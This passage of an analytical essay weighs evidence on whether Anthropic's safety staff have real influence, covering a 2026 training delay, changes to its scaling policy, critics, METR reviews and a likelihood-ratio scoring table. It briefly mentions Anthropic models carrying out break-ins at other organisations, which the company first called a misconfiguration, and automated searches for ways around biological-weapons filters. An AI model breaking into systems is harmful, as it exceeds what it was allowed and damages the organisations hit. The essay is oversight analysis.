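The company's largest decision came on November 30. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned settings that a thief could copy. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused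 the general release of new advanced models.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique published the day before, predicted that Anthropic would end up with a lead of less than a month. If that is right, the delay could erase the company's whole lead.

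But the delay doesn't show that safety staff persuaded Amodei. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted it, and he didn't mention a particular finding. The staff may still have influenced his decision. Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026).

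Anthropic was also under outside pressure. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a sacrifice.

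At the same time, Anthropic announced that it had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are to follow. They are only about 2% of a workforce of more than 5,000, but they come from the teams that build the models. An observer should check in a few months whether they arrived and stayed.

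### Changes to Anthropic's safety framework in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February and has revised it several times since. Anthropic's own log of the changes makes them easy to follow:

| Date | Change | Effect on the safety staff's authority |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Dropped the commitment to pause alone if the required safeguards weren't ready | Weaker |
| February 24 | Added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger, and a roadmap of safety goals | Slightly stronger |
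| March 24 | Published a policy with more ways for staff to report breaches | Stronger |
| April 2 | Made clear that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit | None |
| April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| May 26 | Revised the danger threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

The dropped commitment is the most important change because it leaves safety staff with one fewer rule to cite. GovAI notes, however, that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. The April clarification doesn't help the staff, because the choice still belongs to the leadership.

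Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments", though the company promises to grade itself on them in public. It has met at least one early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 6 Anthropic had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The target, due by January 2027, was to match or beat everything that outside participants in its bug bounty programme had found. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but meeting a hard research goal three months early suggests that this team had the resources it needed.

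Little of this is legally binding. According to the policy, Anthropic handles laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, the critic Amodei was replying to, complained that the separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both that framework and the February rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

The November essay added a promise that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The essay suggests that a law should require 60 to 90 days. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, the current version was still 3.4, from July, so the waiting period is not yet part of the policy.

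The trust's position is also less secure than it looks. It appoints four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders could dissolve it if they all agreed and won a majority of the shareholder vote, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026) quotes a former employee who told The Verge that they didn't believe the trust had "any meaningful power".

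### Anthropic's critics and its answers

Criticism of Anthropic grew harsher as it prepared to sell shares. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two others who know the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre, but this doesn't address the complaint about its culture.

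Amodei's reply to Calvin was more specific. Calvin had listed nine objections, including huge purchases of compute and the dropped commitment to pause. Amodei called four of them ordinary business and admitted that Anthropic could have handled three others better. One of those three was a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins at other organisations were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", not of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from that explanation. A company that takes its safety findings seriously should avoid playing them down to lawmakers.

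Most of these critics object to Anthropic's strategy of building dangerous technology to influence how others build it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project call the November essay a step in the right direction but think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. They may be right, but a safety team could have plenty of influence inside a company whose strategy is a mistake, so this criticism should hardly affect the odds.

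A finding by METR, an outside evaluation group, is more relevant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If so, Anthropic had interpreted its own rule in the less demanding way.

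Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Doing so just before a share sale was awkward for Anthropic, which counts in its favour. It isn't clear from the timing whether METR, the safety staff or someone else was responsible.

### Scoring Anthropic

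| Evidence | Ratio | Friendlier | Harsher | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff against workload | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 | About 150 product engineers began moving to security in April, before the July incidents |
| Compute | 1 | 1 | 1 | Safety used 6% of research compute in one week, with no promise or trend to compare it with |
| Formal authority | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | A safety officer shares release decisions, but the commitment to pause is gone |
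| Authority used, and the November staff moves | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, tightened its biology filters and delayed its next model |
| Warnings overruled, or rules read in the company's favour | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | METR doubted Anthropic's reading of a threshold, and the company walked back its letter to Congress |
| Departures | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | Former staff describe a weaker culture but no particular decision |
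| Fate after reorganisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | There is no dissolved team to trace |
| **All rows multiplied** | **3.1** | **10.5** | **0.50** | |
| **Probability of "understaffed"** | **76%** | **91%** | **34%** | |

The staff row includes only the April transfer, because the November moves came with the training delay and belong with it. The row could also have included testing time, but the only useful figure is that METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release. Without a comparable figure for earlier models, we can't tell whether testers are getting more time or less.

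The fourth row gets 3, slightly more than OpenAI's 2.5, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any major incident. The six-week delay announced in November adds less, because it followed weeks of criticism and no known finding prompted it. It still counts against Mowshowitz's October conclusion, based on Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company would not slow down on its own.

The gap between Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 65% is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety staff have more influence. The ranges overlap almost entirely (34–91% for Anthropic and 27–89% for OpenAI), and reporters have examined OpenAI more closely. If a newspaper reported that Anthropic's executives had rejected a serious warning, and that report got the same 0.7 as the one about OpenAI, Anthropic's figure would fall to 69%.

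There is also some evidence of a shortage. Anthropic moved more than 100 people into safety and security work, in effect acknowledging that it wanted more staff there.

Better evidence may arrive soon. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026), and they have since started work. How much the public learns will depend on what the evaluators can publish. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a fair reason, but the redactions mean readers have to take more on trust.

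### When to withhold a verdict

Two rules help to avoid reading too much into these tables:

- If the friendlier and harsher readers end on opposite sides of 50%, report a leaning and the range. Of the three cases, only the Superalignment team gets a verdict.
- If there isn't one documented case of an overruled objection, a costly delay, a refusal of resources the company could afford, or a team losing its power to object, report the starting odds.

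The second rule applies to Google DeepMind. An outside estimate in 2025 put its technical safety staff at about 30, but the company has published neither its own count nor safety's share of its compute. Its safety framework mentions governance bodies without naming them. As of early December 2026, the company doesn't appear to have announced a pause like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and we don't know whether anyone there has asked for one. There are also no public reports of the company recently breaking up a safety team.

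The right output for Google DeepMind is "50%, no verdict", because the public evidence has left the odds where they started. Giving the vague framework a ratio of 0.9 and everything else a 1 would produce 47%, but that number would look like a finding when it rests on a single guess about a document. The 50% is not a middling grade, and it doesn't mean that Google DeepMind's safety staff have more influence than the Superalignment team had.

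The useful part of the output is a list of missing facts:

- how many people tested each of the last three major models, and for how many days
- what share of the compute they asked for the safety staff received, compared with the product teams
- who makes the final decision on a release, and who can overrule it
- any release that the company delayed or changed because of a safety finding, or any serious objection that it overruled
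- what people who left the safety teams say about particular decisions

A reporter with time for only one of these should pursue the fourth, because a single well-documented case would be enough to start filling in the table.
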